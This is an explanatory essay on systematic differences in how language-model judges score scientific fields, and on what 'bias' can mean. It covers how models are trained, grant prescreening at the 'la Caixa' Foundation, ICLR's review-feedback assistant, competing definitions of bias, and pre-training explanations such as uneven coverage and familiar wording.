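# Inherited bias in language models' judgements of scientific fields, and what evaluators may conclude from them

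## How language models come to judge research

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Research organisations have begun to use these models to assess scientific work. A model can score a published article, rank ideas for experiments, pick out weak grant applications, or advise a student on which branch of science to enter. Each of these is a verdict, meaning a judgement about research that somebody may act on, as is a refusal to help with an experiment.

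A language model's verdicts can differ systematically between fields, where a field may be a whole discipline or a topic or method within one. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. One model tended to give high scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and low scores to work involving surveys, patients and students. The high-scoring papers may have been better, or the model may have picked up a preference from the text it learned from or from the people who later rated its answers. The way developers build a model helps explain why these possibilities are hard to separate.

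### From raw text to an assistant

The first and largest stage is pre-training, which uses an enormous corpus of web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. Software cuts this text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is small. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the penalty a little smaller. People tend to praise some kinds of study and complain about others, so a model that predicts their words well will reproduce some of those patterns, even though nobody labels papers as good or bad at this stage.

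Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If someone gives it an abstract and asks for a rating, it may produce a rating, a second abstract, or a list of further questions, since any of these could follow the request on a web page.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with examples of instructions and good responses. They then show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a separate reward model to score answers as those people would. In a common version, if the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted probability that people will choose A is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). This is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant,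 through trial and reward, so that its answers earn higher scores.

A preference between fields could enter at any of these points. Thelwall names three possible sources: the human-written training texts, the reinforcement learning stage, and leanings that developers add on purpose, for political reasons or to reduce risk. An evaluator can't tell from the assistant's verdict which of them produced the preference.

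### From a prompt to a score

A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate texts or ideas. The simplest kind needs no special training. The user gives the model criteria, a scale and the text, then reads the score at the end of its answer.

In Thelwall's study, for example, a model scores articles on the scale of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national exercise in which experts assess the research of British universities. The REF defines quality as rigour, originality and significance, and its scale runs from 1\* for nationally relevant work to 4\* for world-leading work. Thelwall first gives the model the official REF wording for health and life sciences as its standing instructions. Thelwall then uses a second message to request a score from 1\* to 4\*, with fractions allowed, and to set the layout of the answer: a short report and a score for each of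 the three criteria, then an overall report and score. The article comes last, either as title and abstract alone or with the full text.

A single run gives an unreliable score because the program normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can yield 2.5 on one occasion and 3 on the next. Thelwall submitted every article five times and averaged the five overall scores; runs of 2.5, 3, 2.5, 3 and 3, for instance, would give 2.8. Such averages correlate more strongly with expert scores than single runs do, but averaging does not remove a consistent bias. If a model tends to mark down questionnaire studies, all five scores will tend to be too low, and so will their average.

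Many studies give the model only a paper's title and abstract. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) call the resulting scores guesses, because an abstract does not contain enough information to evaluate an article. The scores nevertheless correlate with expert judgements. Nobody knows why, but Sandström and Thelwall suggest that models may pick up on topics and choices of method that experts tend to rate above or below average. If so, sensitivity to topic is part of what makes the scores useful, and removing the bias without making them less useful would be difficult.

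### Proposals, advice and refusals

A grant proposal gives a judge less evidence than a finished article because it has no results yet. Sandström and Thelwall asked models to score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, rating the research question, the methodology and the applicant's competence from 0 to 4. Their prompt repeated the year 1994 so that models would not mark proposals down for being out of date. On the methodology scale, a conventional method that suits its purpose earns a 2, while a 4 requires original or hard-to-obtain material, or a technique the applicant developed that was original at the time. A scale like this will tend to favour fields in which new techniques are common, so some differences between fields come from the scale and would remain if someone else applied it.

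Language models judge research less formally when they give advice. A doctoral student may ask which subfield has a future, or a laboratory may ask which of ten ideas to pursue. The model may rank the options or just write more enthusiastically about one of them. Often it states no criterion and leaves no record that anyone could audit.

Decisions to help or refuse differ again, because they need not involve rating the research. When a virologist asks for a laboratory protocol, the assistant may answer, answer in part, or decline. The company that runs the service may add standing instructions that affect the outcome, and a separate filter may stop a request before the model processes it. The access path is everything between the user and the answer, and the same model can help on one path and refuse on another.

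### Two systems in use

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, uses language models to screen out some applications to its biomedical research programme before peer review. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. The foundation's team further trained three biomedical language models on past proposals and the scores, from 1 to 8, that peer reviewers had given them, rather than prompting a chatbot. Each model sorts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class, and the system flags the proposal only if all three models place it in the bottom class. In the 2023 call, the bottom class meant a score below 5.54.

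Two people who have sat on the programme's selection committees check each proposal the models flag. The programme rejects the proposal only if neither has a reasonable doubt about the flag. Otherwise, it goes to peer review with the rest. In 2023 the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals. The checkers confirmed 63 of the flags and sent the other 35 proposals to peer review. One of those reached the final panel, and none won funding.

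An earlier trial, in 2022, is more revealing because the foundation ran the models alongside its normal process without acting on their output, so it could see whether screening would have removed any eventual winners. The models unanimously flagged 116 of 546 proposals. One of these went on to win a grant, although both human reviewers had agreed to discard it. The reviewers also received a few unflagged proposals in the same batch, and would have discarded one that later won a grant. Both winners looked very different from the projects that usually succeed in the programme, so unfamiliar work was a problem for the reviewers as well as the models.

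The reviewers worried afterwards that knowing about the flag would make them less neutral. The foundation replied that sending a weak proposal to peer review is a much smaller mistake than discarding a good one, so a reviewer in doubt has good reason to rescue the proposal. This rule is sensible, but it helps only when a reviewer is in doubt, and neither reviewer was in doubt about the funded proposal.

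The foundation still uses the system. "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* for 2026 lists 800 proposals, of which 78 were eliminated after the models flagged them and two evaluators confirmed the flag. The share that went forward ranged from 86.7% in infectious diseases to 92.6% in cardiovascular and metabolic diseases. These areas lost 16 and 9 proposals respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the published figures do not show how many proposals the models flagged in each area before the evaluators reviewed them. Under the rules in "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026), the lead investigators of a proposal that fails this check may not lead another in the next edition.

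The review assistant at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, had a much smaller role. It commented on the reviews and gave no verdict on the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of five calls to a language model: two drafted comments on a review, one merged the drafts, one removed anything wrong or petty, and one formatted the rest. Automated tests then blocked any comment that failed basic checks. The assistant asked reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed to passages that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. It never received the reviewers' scores, and reviewers could ignore its comments.

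Thakkar and colleagues assigned reviews to the assistant at random, which makes the results unusually easy to interpret. Reviewers updated 5,031 of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, or 26.6%, which is the source of the widely cited figure of 27%. In the control group, 9.4% of reviews changed. Comparing these rates slightly overstates the assistant's effect, because the 26.6% leaves out some 3,500 reviews that were selected but received no comments, mostly because they were already well written. When those are included, at least 22% of the selected reviews changed, still more than twice the control rate. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

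### Too much to read

Both systems respond to a shortage of expert readers. Submissions to ICLR rose by 47% in 2024 and by 61% in 2025. Applications to 12 research funders also rose, by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Reviewers decline nine in ten requests from UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, according to a personal communication cited by Sandström and Thelwall.

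The clearest figures come from arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields post papers, often before peer review. Volunteer moderators check the submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total roughly doubled in eight years, then doubled again in two. Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make research faster and easier, and notes that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

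On 1 October 2026 arXiv therefore capped every submitter at two papers a month. No one may have more than three active submissions at once, and rejected papers count towards the total (Avasthi, 2026). The limit applies only to the person who submits, so the science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having members take turns submitting. Boboris presents the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Avasthi objects that it makes the amount of science that enters the record each month depend on how many hours volunteer moderators can work. Neither proposes having a language model screen papers instead, but anyone who wants to lift the cap without finding more moderators will be tempted to try one.

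### Why a field is not like a person

Much of the concern about automated review has been about how it treats researchers. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) took ten articles from a leading general science journal, replaced the real authors with invented ones at four American universities, and had GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, assess the otherwise identical texts. In the physical, biological and social sciences, the model gave lower quality scores to papers with a low-prestige affiliation. The experiment works because an author's name and affiliation can be changed without changing the science, which also means the bias can be remedied by hiding them.

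A study's field cannot be separated from its content. A nursing survey cannot be turned into a genetics study and remain the same study, so an auditor cannot change the field while holding the work fixed, and an editor cannot hide the field from the judge.

The consequences also differ, because when a judge marks down applicants from little-known universities, the grant may go to someone at a famous one who would study much the same thing, whereas marking down a field leaves some questions unstudied. Northwestern's *AI is changing who wins research grants* points out that public funding decisions help determine which fields gain momentum. Sikimić (2025), in *Fair or Flawed?*, opposes full automation of grant review partly because it could neglect diversity and exploration.

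Such an effect could also reinforce itself. The "la Caixa" Foundation plans to retrain its models every year on data from the latest call. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect the examples of weak proposals to include those that the triage discarded, which no peer reviewer scored. If the models underrated a topic one year, the discarded proposals on that topic would then help train them to flag similar ones the next year, unless the experts who curate the data noticed.

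## What counts as a bias towards a scientific field

A model that gives survey research lower scores than virology treats the two fields differently, but calling the difference a bias is a further claim, and people mean different things by "bias". Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, looked for an agreed definition in work on language models and suspected that none exists. Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues had already observed in *Bias in peer review* (2013) that the idea that human reviewers are biased depends on an ideal of good reviewing that usually stays implicit.

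### Five notions that are easily confused

Inaccuracy is the distance between a model's scores and the right ones, in either direction. A model that scores half of all surveys one point too high and the other half one point too low is badly inaccurate, but its errors cancel out across surveys as a group. Thelwall uses "bias" to mean systematic error, which does not cancel out over a large number of papers.

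Topic disparity is a difference between the average verdicts on two fields, whatever causes it. Anyone with the model's scores can calculate it, but it doesn't show what verdict either field deserves. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, compare inferring bias from a difference to inferring causation from a correlation. They use "disparity" more narrowly, for a causal effect with an unjustified step in its pathway.

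Prominence is how often a model mentions or recommends a field. In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025) asked ChatGPT 5 for pairs of contemporary schools in sociology whose followers consider each other's work worthless. The eight pairs it listed left out world-systems theory, which a classic handbook of sociological theory covers, and included "Functionalism (Residual)", a name that returned no results in Scopus, a large database of publications. This list shows which schools the model mentions, but not how it would score their articles. A field can be prominent because many people work in it, or because people argue about it a lot.

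A model's preference is its tendency to choose one field over another when it has to choose, whether or not it has desires. Traag and Waltman point out that somebody who always takes an apple rather than a pear isn't biased, because there is no ideal that people should want apples and pears equally. Somebody who keeps picking articles by men over similar articles by women does violate an ideal. A choice between virology and nursing research could resemble either case, since a student may follow their own taste but a funding panel usually has rules about what it should reward.

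Field bias is a systematic departure of a model's verdicts on a field from a named reference standard, such as the scores that experts gave. Its relation to topic disparity is simple arithmetic. Let *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub> be the model's average scores for fields A and B, *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> the averages under the standard, and *b*<sub>A</sub> and *b*<sub>B</sub> the model's average departures from it, so that *b*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>. Then

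*m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub> = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) + (*b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>).

The left-hand side is the topic disparity. It mixes a gap that the standard also contains with a gap that the model adds, and the model's scores alone cannot separate them. Suppose a model gives virus studies an average of 2.8 and surveys an average of 2.3. The conclusion depends entirely on what the experts gave:

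| Experts: virus studies | Experts: surveys | Model's departure: virus studies | Model's departure: surveys | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 2.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | Slightly strict with both fields |
| 2.7 | 2.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 | Biased against surveys, by 0.4 relative to virus studies |
| 2.9 | 2.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | Biased towards surveys, by 0.3 relative to virus studies |

In the last row, the model marks surveys below virus studies but is still biased in favour of surveys, because the experts marked surveys even lower.

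### How researchers define bias

Thelwall defines bias as any systematic deviation from the correct quality score, and suggests that the correct score might be the mean or most common score from a large group of human experts. A model is then biased if it tends to score a topic relatively high or low compared with those experts. A model that is equally harsh on everything is not biased in this relative sense.

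A model's apparent bias can also depend on whether its scores are compared with the experts' mean score or their most common score. If six experts give a paper 3, two give it 2 and two give it 1, the most common score is 3 and the mean is 2.4. A model that gives the paper 2.7 is too low compared with the most common score and too high compared with the mean. If experts tend to split in this way over papers in one field and agree about papers in another, the choice of measure could change which field the model appears to favour.

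Resnik defines bias without reference to a correct answer. The definition starts from the most relevant sense in a psychological dictionary, an inclination or predisposition for or against something, and is based on how much a model's output depends on its input. Let *P*(*o*) be the probability of each output before the model receives a particular input, and *P*(*o*|*a*) the probability after it receives input *a*. Resnik measures the distance between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D* = Σ *P*(*o*|*a*) log [*P*(*o*|*a*)/*P*(*o*)], which is zero when they are identical, and defines bias as 1/*D*.

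Suppose a judge can only answer "strong" or "weak", and answers "strong" for half of all papers. If one paper raises the probability of "strong" to 90%, *D* is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms) and the bias is about 2.7. If the paper raises it only to 55%, *D* is about 0.005 and the bias is about 200. A judge that gives the same answers whatever it reads has infinite bias. Resnik regards bias in this sense as value-free, because prior expectations are essential to learning.

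Resnik measures harmful bias by comparing the model's outputs with those it would produce if the input left out any information that it would be wrong to use. The printed formula again takes the inverse of the divergence between the two sets of outputs. This appears to be a mistake, because harmful bias would then be infinite when the forbidden information made no difference. The divergence itself fits Resnik's description.

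Somebody still has to decide which information is forbidden, and a fact is not acceptable to use just because it is true. In Resnik's example, nurses are likely to wear blue at work and likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. A system may use the first fact to guess who is a nurse, but in many contexts it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Similarly, a model judge may use the fact that a study relies on interviews if this affects how well the study supports its conclusion. Using it only because interview studies seldom appear in famous journals looks more like using the dress to guess who is a nurse.

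Social psychologists often use "bias" to mean a stereotyped association. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, and note that disciplines differ in how they use the word. They asked eight models to attach one of two group labels to each word in a list. In one example, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, labelled seven subjects "girl" and seven "boy". Five of the seven "girl" subjects were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven "boy" subjects were in science, engineering or mathematics. A second test asked for decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on management. Most models tended to pick Ben, including GPT-4, even though it overwhelmingly disagrees with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

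These tests also have a reference standard. Bai and colleagues compare the association scores with zero and the decisions with 50%, which assumes that the results should be equal for both groups. That assumption makes good sense for Julia and Ben but less for fields, because nobody has shown that "rigorous" applies equally well to every discipline. A model that linked "rigorous" with virology more than with education research would be biased by this standard, but might be unbiased by Thelwall's if experts also scored virology higher.

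The philosopher Thomas Kelly proposes, much like Thelwall, that bias in general is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. *Bias*, a review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that some systematic mistakes are not biases. For example, a basketball referee might always penalise the attacking player after a collision, even when the defender stepped into the way and committed the foul. Because the referee does this to both teams equally, the referee seems incompetent rather than biased.

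If a model misreads a certain kind of statistical table equally often in every field, that is not a field bias. But if only one field uses such tables, the same mistake lowers only that field's scores. This is a field bias, even though nothing in the model singles the field out. Teaching the model to read the tables would remove it, whereas a prejudice against the field would need a different remedy.

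### What to compare a verdict with

Most research funders would recognise the average judgement of many experts as the standard, since a model judge would support or replace expert judgement. Averaging evens out individual reviewers' moods and tastes, but leaves any prejudice that most reviewers share. The choice of experts also affects the result. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Terms in journal articles associating with high quality*, cite evidence that reviewers with the most expertise can be the most critical, so a field might score lower with its own specialists than with outsiders.

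Expert scores for individual articles are also hard to obtain. For the same study, Thelwall and colleagues received provisional scores for 148,977 articles from the 2021 round of Britain's Research Excellence Framework. They deleted the data in May 2022 for confidentiality, so nobody can use them to check a newer model.

Recorded outcomes, such as citations or later discoveries, do not depend on one panel's opinion, but they have biases of their own. Thelwall and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that articles based on interviews, case studies, focus groups and ethnographies tend to receive fewer citations in most fields, while articles that mention questionnaires tend to receive more. In library and information studies, the qualitative methods had no such disadvantage. An evaluator who used citations as the standard would therefore expect a good judge to rate questionnaire studies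 higher and interview studies lower, and would have to adjust that expectation for each discipline.

Outcomes also exist only for work that was approved. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, imagines a program that selects mathematics students and was trained on records of which admitted students went on to successful careers. Those records don't show how rejected applicants would have done. Grant data have the same gap, and it will be widest in the fields that past panels funded least.

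An evaluator can use an equal-treatment rule to detect bias without knowing the correct score. The evaluator changes something that ought not to matter and checks whether the verdict changes. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) varied the affiliation, gender, seniority and publication history of a paper's authors, and found that models strongly favoured authors from highly ranked institutions.

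The test works poorly for fields, because changing a study's field changes the study. Traag and Waltman face the same problem with interdisciplinary papers and say they have no definitive answer. A cruder rule would require every field to receive the same average score, but this assumes the work in every field is equally good, which is part of what an evaluator wants to find out.

The easiest comparison is with another model. If two models differ systematically in how they judge a topic, at least one of them must depart from any single correct standard, as Thelwall argues about two models that disagreed over virus studies and machine learning. The comparison cannot show which one. Agreement is even less informative, because both models may have learned the same prejudice from similar texts.

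These standards can give conflicting answers about the same model even when nobody has made a mistake. The claim that a model is biased against surveys is therefore incomplete without the standard it departs from. Expert scores seem the best default for a judge that assists a panel, provided that the experts include people who know the field and the evaluator has some evidence that they were fair. An equal-treatment test is stronger where it applies. For fields, it applies to features, such as wording, that a researcher can change without changing the science.

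### Describing, evaluating and prescribing

"Surveys score lower than virus studies" is a descriptive statement. "Surveys score unfairly low" is evaluative, because it says something is wrong. "Do not use this model to rank grant applications" is prescriptive, because it tells somebody what to do. Evaluative and prescriptive statements are both normative.

Data can establish the description, but the evaluation also needs a standard that the model ought to meet. Traag and Waltman build this requirement into their definition of a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, since whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that data cannot settle. The prescription requires comparing the model with the alternatives. A model that underrates surveys may still be better than an exhausted panel that underrates them more, and a model with no measurable bias may be the wrong choice if applicants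 cannot appeal.

A finding of field bias can be purely descriptive if evaluators name the standard they used. Somebody who thinks a panel was wrong can still accept that "the model scores surveys 0.4 points lower, relative to virus studies, than this panel did". The problem arises when evaluators also use "bias" as a criticism without arguing for it. Thelwall first defines bias as a deviation from expert scores and later says that it suggests "systematic unfairness", which follows only if the experts were fair. If they were prejudiced against surveys, a model that scored surveys higher than they did would be biased by this definition but fairer than the experts.

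Philosophers disagree about whether "bias" can ever be neutral. Antony (2022) says the word usually connotes something bad but fundamentally means only a tendency. Antony's example is a bent coin that lands on one side more often, which is biased even though there is nothing wrong with it. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that the word has a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly (2025), in *In Defense of Bias*, replies that some non-evaluative uses are legitimate. An evaluator doesn't have to settle the dispute, but should expect many readers to take the word as an accusation.

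"Quality" in the British exercise is similarly both a number that assessors can record and a term of praise. The score also affected funding. When Thelwall and colleagues wrote, the system gave full funding to work with the top score of 4\*, a quarter of that to work with 3\*, and nothing to the rest.

"Over-refusal" is a common term for a model's refusal to help with requests that it should have answered, so using the term involves a judgement about what the model should have done. An evaluator can report that a model declined 30 of 100 requests from virologists without making that judgement, but must decide how many of the 30 it should have answered before saying that it over-refused.

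Models can also separate description from evaluation. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pair of buffalo-hide boots. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34% as morally wrong. An evaluator who asked only whether the statements were speciesist would have learned little about whether the models would classify them as wrong. Similarly, a model's statement that a study uses a small sample does not show whether the model will mark the study down.

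### When the experts mark a field down

The British exercise is a real case where the human standard is in doubt. Thelwall and colleagues matched the 2021 scores to the titles, abstracts and keywords of 122,331 articles from 2014 to 2020, across 34 fields. They looked for phrases of one to five words that appeared unusually often at one level of quality. For instance, "funded by" would stand out if it appeared in 1% of low-scoring articles, 2% of middling ones and 5% of top ones.

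Many of the strongest signals concerned style. "Here we show that" was associated with high scores in several sciences, probably because it is the house style of prestigious journals. "We" appeared in 99% of abstracts in *Nature*, compared with 61% overall. Words such as "interviews", "themes" and "qualitative" were associated with low scores in parts of health, psychology and engineering. Research about students and education also tended to score lower in several areas, though not in the education panel. No arts or humanities field had a statistically significant term of its own, nor did sociology or law, so the finding does not cover every discipline where qualitative work is common.

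Thelwall and colleagues give three possible explanations. Researchers who do such work may tend to be less competent, world-leading research of this kind may be harder to produce, or the assessors may not value it. They add some less obvious ones. The exercise may have pushed people who mainly teach into publishing research about teaching, in competition with people who had more time for research. Skilled qualitative researchers may also use more precise terms than "themes", so the word would appear mainly in weaker papers.

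If the standard is the panels' scores, a model that marks interview studies down as much as the panels did is unbiased, and a model that scores them level with clinical trials is biased in their favour. But if the panels undervalued interview studies, the second model may be fairer. Thelwall calls it "perhaps a philosophical question" whether the low scores show a human bias, but part of the question can be tested. Assessors trained in qualitative methods could rescore the same articles without knowing the original scores. Higher scores would suggest that the work is not simply weak, although these assessors might themselves favour qualitative research.

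Thelwall and colleagues don't choose between the explanations, but they suggest that qualitative research may need special consideration, as interdisciplinary research already receives, because a healthy research system needs a variety of methods. A recommendation like this can be justified without a finding of unfairness.

A model that learned to reward the phrase "here we show that" would give lower scores to fields whose authors write in the third person. Traag and Waltman discuss a similar case, in which an American employer required a high-school diploma that the job did not need, and so excluded more applicants of some races. They call this a diploma bias that produces a racial disparity. In their terms, the model would have a style bias that produces a disparity between fields, and the remedy would be to stop it rewarding the phrase.

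### Weak methods and faithful copies

Sometimes a field's methods are weaker for the purpose at hand. In medicine, formal hierarchies of evidence rank a randomised trial, in which neither patients nor doctors know who receives the drug, far above a professional's opinion. Thelwall and colleagues describe this as a legitimate kind of methods bias. A judge that applies such a hierarchy correctly will produce a topic disparity but no field bias. The hierarchy suits studies of whether a treatment works, but it is much less useful for judging studies of why patients stop taking it. A judge that applies it to the latter is using the wrong standard.

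When a field's average quality is low, a model may also judge papers by their field. Suppose that the papers in some field deserve 2.2 on average, and a model gives every one of them 2.2. Its average departure from the correct scores is zero, so it has no field bias. Yet a paper that deserves 3.5 loses 1.3 points because of its field. An evaluator would detect this by applying Resnik's first measure within the field, because the model's output does not depend on the paper. An audit should therefore check a field's best papers separately, as well as the average.

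A model that exactly copies a prejudiced panel has all of the panel's prejudice when measured against a fairer standard, but no error or bias when measured against the panel's own scores. An evaluator who tests a model only on the scores it learned to imitate can therefore find out how well it copies them, but not whether those scores were sound. This matters for screening systems that learn from past reviewers, because agreement with those reviewers is the most convenient measure of success.

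Some inherited biases are harder to recognise. Johnson describes a reviewer who ignores applicants' gender and relies only on standardised test scores. If women score lower because they had less help to prepare, the reviewer's results will still reflect that unequal treatment. A model that rewards large samples could disadvantage a poorly funded field in the same way, even if nobody on the original panel disliked the field. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the task is to judge a paper's evidence or its researchers' ability, given the funding they had.

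### Schools with no common standard

The hardest case is a dispute over what counts as good work. Positivist sociologists look for regularities they can measure objectively, while interpretivists hold that there is no neutral standpoint from which to measure them. Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda tested whether instructions could make ChatGPT take sides in disputes like this one. In their second experiment, they collected 3,940 articles from five pairs of contrasting schools and had GPT-4o-mini score each article under five sets of instructions. One set was neutral, and the other four told the model to hold the beliefs of either the article's school or the opposing school, with or without adding that it valued the other side's beliefs less.

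Articles from seven of the ten schools got their lowest average score when the model held the opposing beliefs and valued the article's own side less. The largest effect was on interpretivist research, which scored much lower when the model had positivist instructions. Marxist sociology and materialist feminism were exceptions and did not lose points under the opposing instructions. The researchers found no written report that gave the article's school as the reason for a low score, so a reader of the reports would not have noticed the partisanship.

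The experiment shows that a prompt can introduce a bias, but it doesn't show that the model already had one. It also exposes a weakness in using expert scores as the standard. Suppose that 70 positivists each give an interpretivist article 2 and 30 interpretivists each give it 4, for a mean of 2.6. If the proportions were reversed, the same article would have a mean of 3.4. The "correct" score therefore depends partly on which school has more members, and a model that matches it will reproduce the balance of power in the discipline.

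The British exercise asks assessors to judge all types of research "on a fair and equal basis", but this principle does not define rigour. Thelwall and colleagues note that a positivist may take rigour to mean reproducibility, while others may look for reflexivity (a researcher's attention to their own influence on the findings), a coherent interpretation and rich context. Johnson, discussing Kelly's account, observes that people often disagree about who is biased because they disagree about which norms are genuine. Positivists and researchers with other standards of rigour could therefore each sincerely call the same model biased against them.

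An evaluator can still compare the score a model gives an article with the scores that members of each school would give it, and report the differences for each school separately. This would show which school's standard the model follows, but not which school is right. A single figure for "bias" would hide the disagreement, because the evaluator would have to choose one school's standard to calculate it.

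## How pre-training can shape a judgement about a field

An evaluator can measure a field bias without knowing what caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause. A company can change its post-training in the next release, but a bias that comes from the pre-training corpus may appear in every model trained on similar text. Pre-training could create such a bias in several ways, and each would produce a different pattern in the model's judgements.

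### Uneven coverage

The corpus may contain much more text about some fields than others, so the model has less practice with the others. In a field with little coverage, it is likely to miss what is new about a result and fall back on remarks that would suit any paper. Its scores in that field are therefore likely to bunch together and fail to separate good papers from weak ones, but poor coverage does not predict whether they will be too high or too low overall.

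Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, tested the coverage explanation on a related problem, the quality of models' research ideas. They gave 26 models the background and central question of recent preprints and asked for hypotheses, which the preprints' authors then rated. Ideas in social science received the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, although the gaps between fields were small.

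If social science did badly because models had seldom met its language, that language should be rare in training text. Bao and colleagues took the inputs for 100 random papers in each of four fields and looked for their word sequences in a public sample of Dolma, an open pre-training corpus. The sample holds about 10 billion tokens. These are the shares of sequences that occurred in it at least once:

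| Field | Three-word sequences | Four-word sequences | Five-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 66.0% | 35.2% | 15.5% |
| Chemistry | 64.9% | 34.3% | 14.4% |
| Medicine | 72.2% | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| Social science | 71.4% | 38.6% | 16.3% |

Social science, the field with the worst ideas, was one of the two fields whose language the sample covered best. It had better coverage than biology and chemistry at every sequence length and on three measures of how often the sequences occurred.

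This is a crude test. Social scientists write about schools, families and voters in words that are also common on news sites and forums, so a match does not show that the corpus contains much social science research. It also concerns ideas that models generated, and a model could be poor at proposing hypotheses in a field yet fair when scoring them. Still, the result counts against the simplest version of the coverage explanation.

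Bao and colleagues suggest that theoretical pluralism may better explain the low ratings. Where several schools offer competing accounts of the same phenomenon, a model that reproduces the most common pattern in its training text has little to converge on, and an expert from another school may reject a coherent idea. They did not test this interpretation directly, but they found evidence against another explanation, that models repeat folk wisdom about human behaviour. Folk wisdom should seem obvious but likely to be true, whereas the experts rated the social science ideas as the least likely to be true.

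### Familiar wording

A familiarity effect is a model's tendency to score text higher because the text is more predictable to the model. Researchers usually measure predictability by perplexity, which they calculate from the same penalty used in pre-training. They average the penalty, −log *p*, over all the tokens in a text and raise *e* to that average. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

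*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports an early example, in which GPT-4 and human experts scored the same machine-written summaries. The summaries GPT-4 scored highest had lower average perplexity than those the experts scored highest, and the summaries it marked down had higher average perplexity than those the experts marked down. Predictable wording affected GPT-4's scores more than the experts'.

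The effect may also explain why model judges tend to favour their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), nearly every judge preferred answers with lower perplexity, meaning more predictable text, whether or not it had written them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) extends the comparison to families of related models from one developer. Judges gave text from their own family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, or a typical token probability of about one half, compared with −1.38, or about one quarter, for text from other families. Adjusting for predictability cut the estimated preference for the judge's own family by 61%.

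That adjustment does not prove that predictability caused the preference, because good writing may also be easier to predict. Some of the "familiarity" would then be quality that a judge ought to reward.

The familiarity effect predicts an advantage for scientific fields with standard phrasing. Reports of clinical trials follow a fixed order and reuse the same expressions, while an ethnographer may write every paper differently. The effect also predicts that an author could raise a paper's score by making its wording more conventional, without changing the science. This makes familiarity easier to test than most explanations of a disparity between topics.

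Comparing models may not expose a familiarity effect. Bao and colleagues measured the perplexity of AI-generated hypotheses with four models from different developers. The models' scores correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.94, but not with the experts' ratings of novelty. If the same sentences are predictable to all four models, replacing one judge with another will leave most of the effect in place.

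Familiarity alone seems unlikely to explain why one of Thelwall's models scored virus and gene studies above studies of patients and students. The language of medicine and social science was more common in the Dolma sample than the language of biology, so familiar wording should have raised the scores of the patient and student studies. But counts of short word sequences are only a rough guide to perplexity, and a technical abstract full of rare terms may still follow a very predictable template.

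### Praise and doubt

A model also learns to associate fields with praise or doubt, because people call physics a hard science, complain that psychology experiments fail to replicate, and announce revolutions in genetics. Resnik argues that pre-training cannot separate these associations from ordinary knowledge. The word "nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of what nurses do, and near "she" because nurses have tended to be women. Training reinforces both patterns because both improve prediction. By the same reasoning, a model would learn to associate "prestigious" with some fields, which reflects their reputation, in the same way as it learns to associate "randomised" with clinical trials, which reflects their method.

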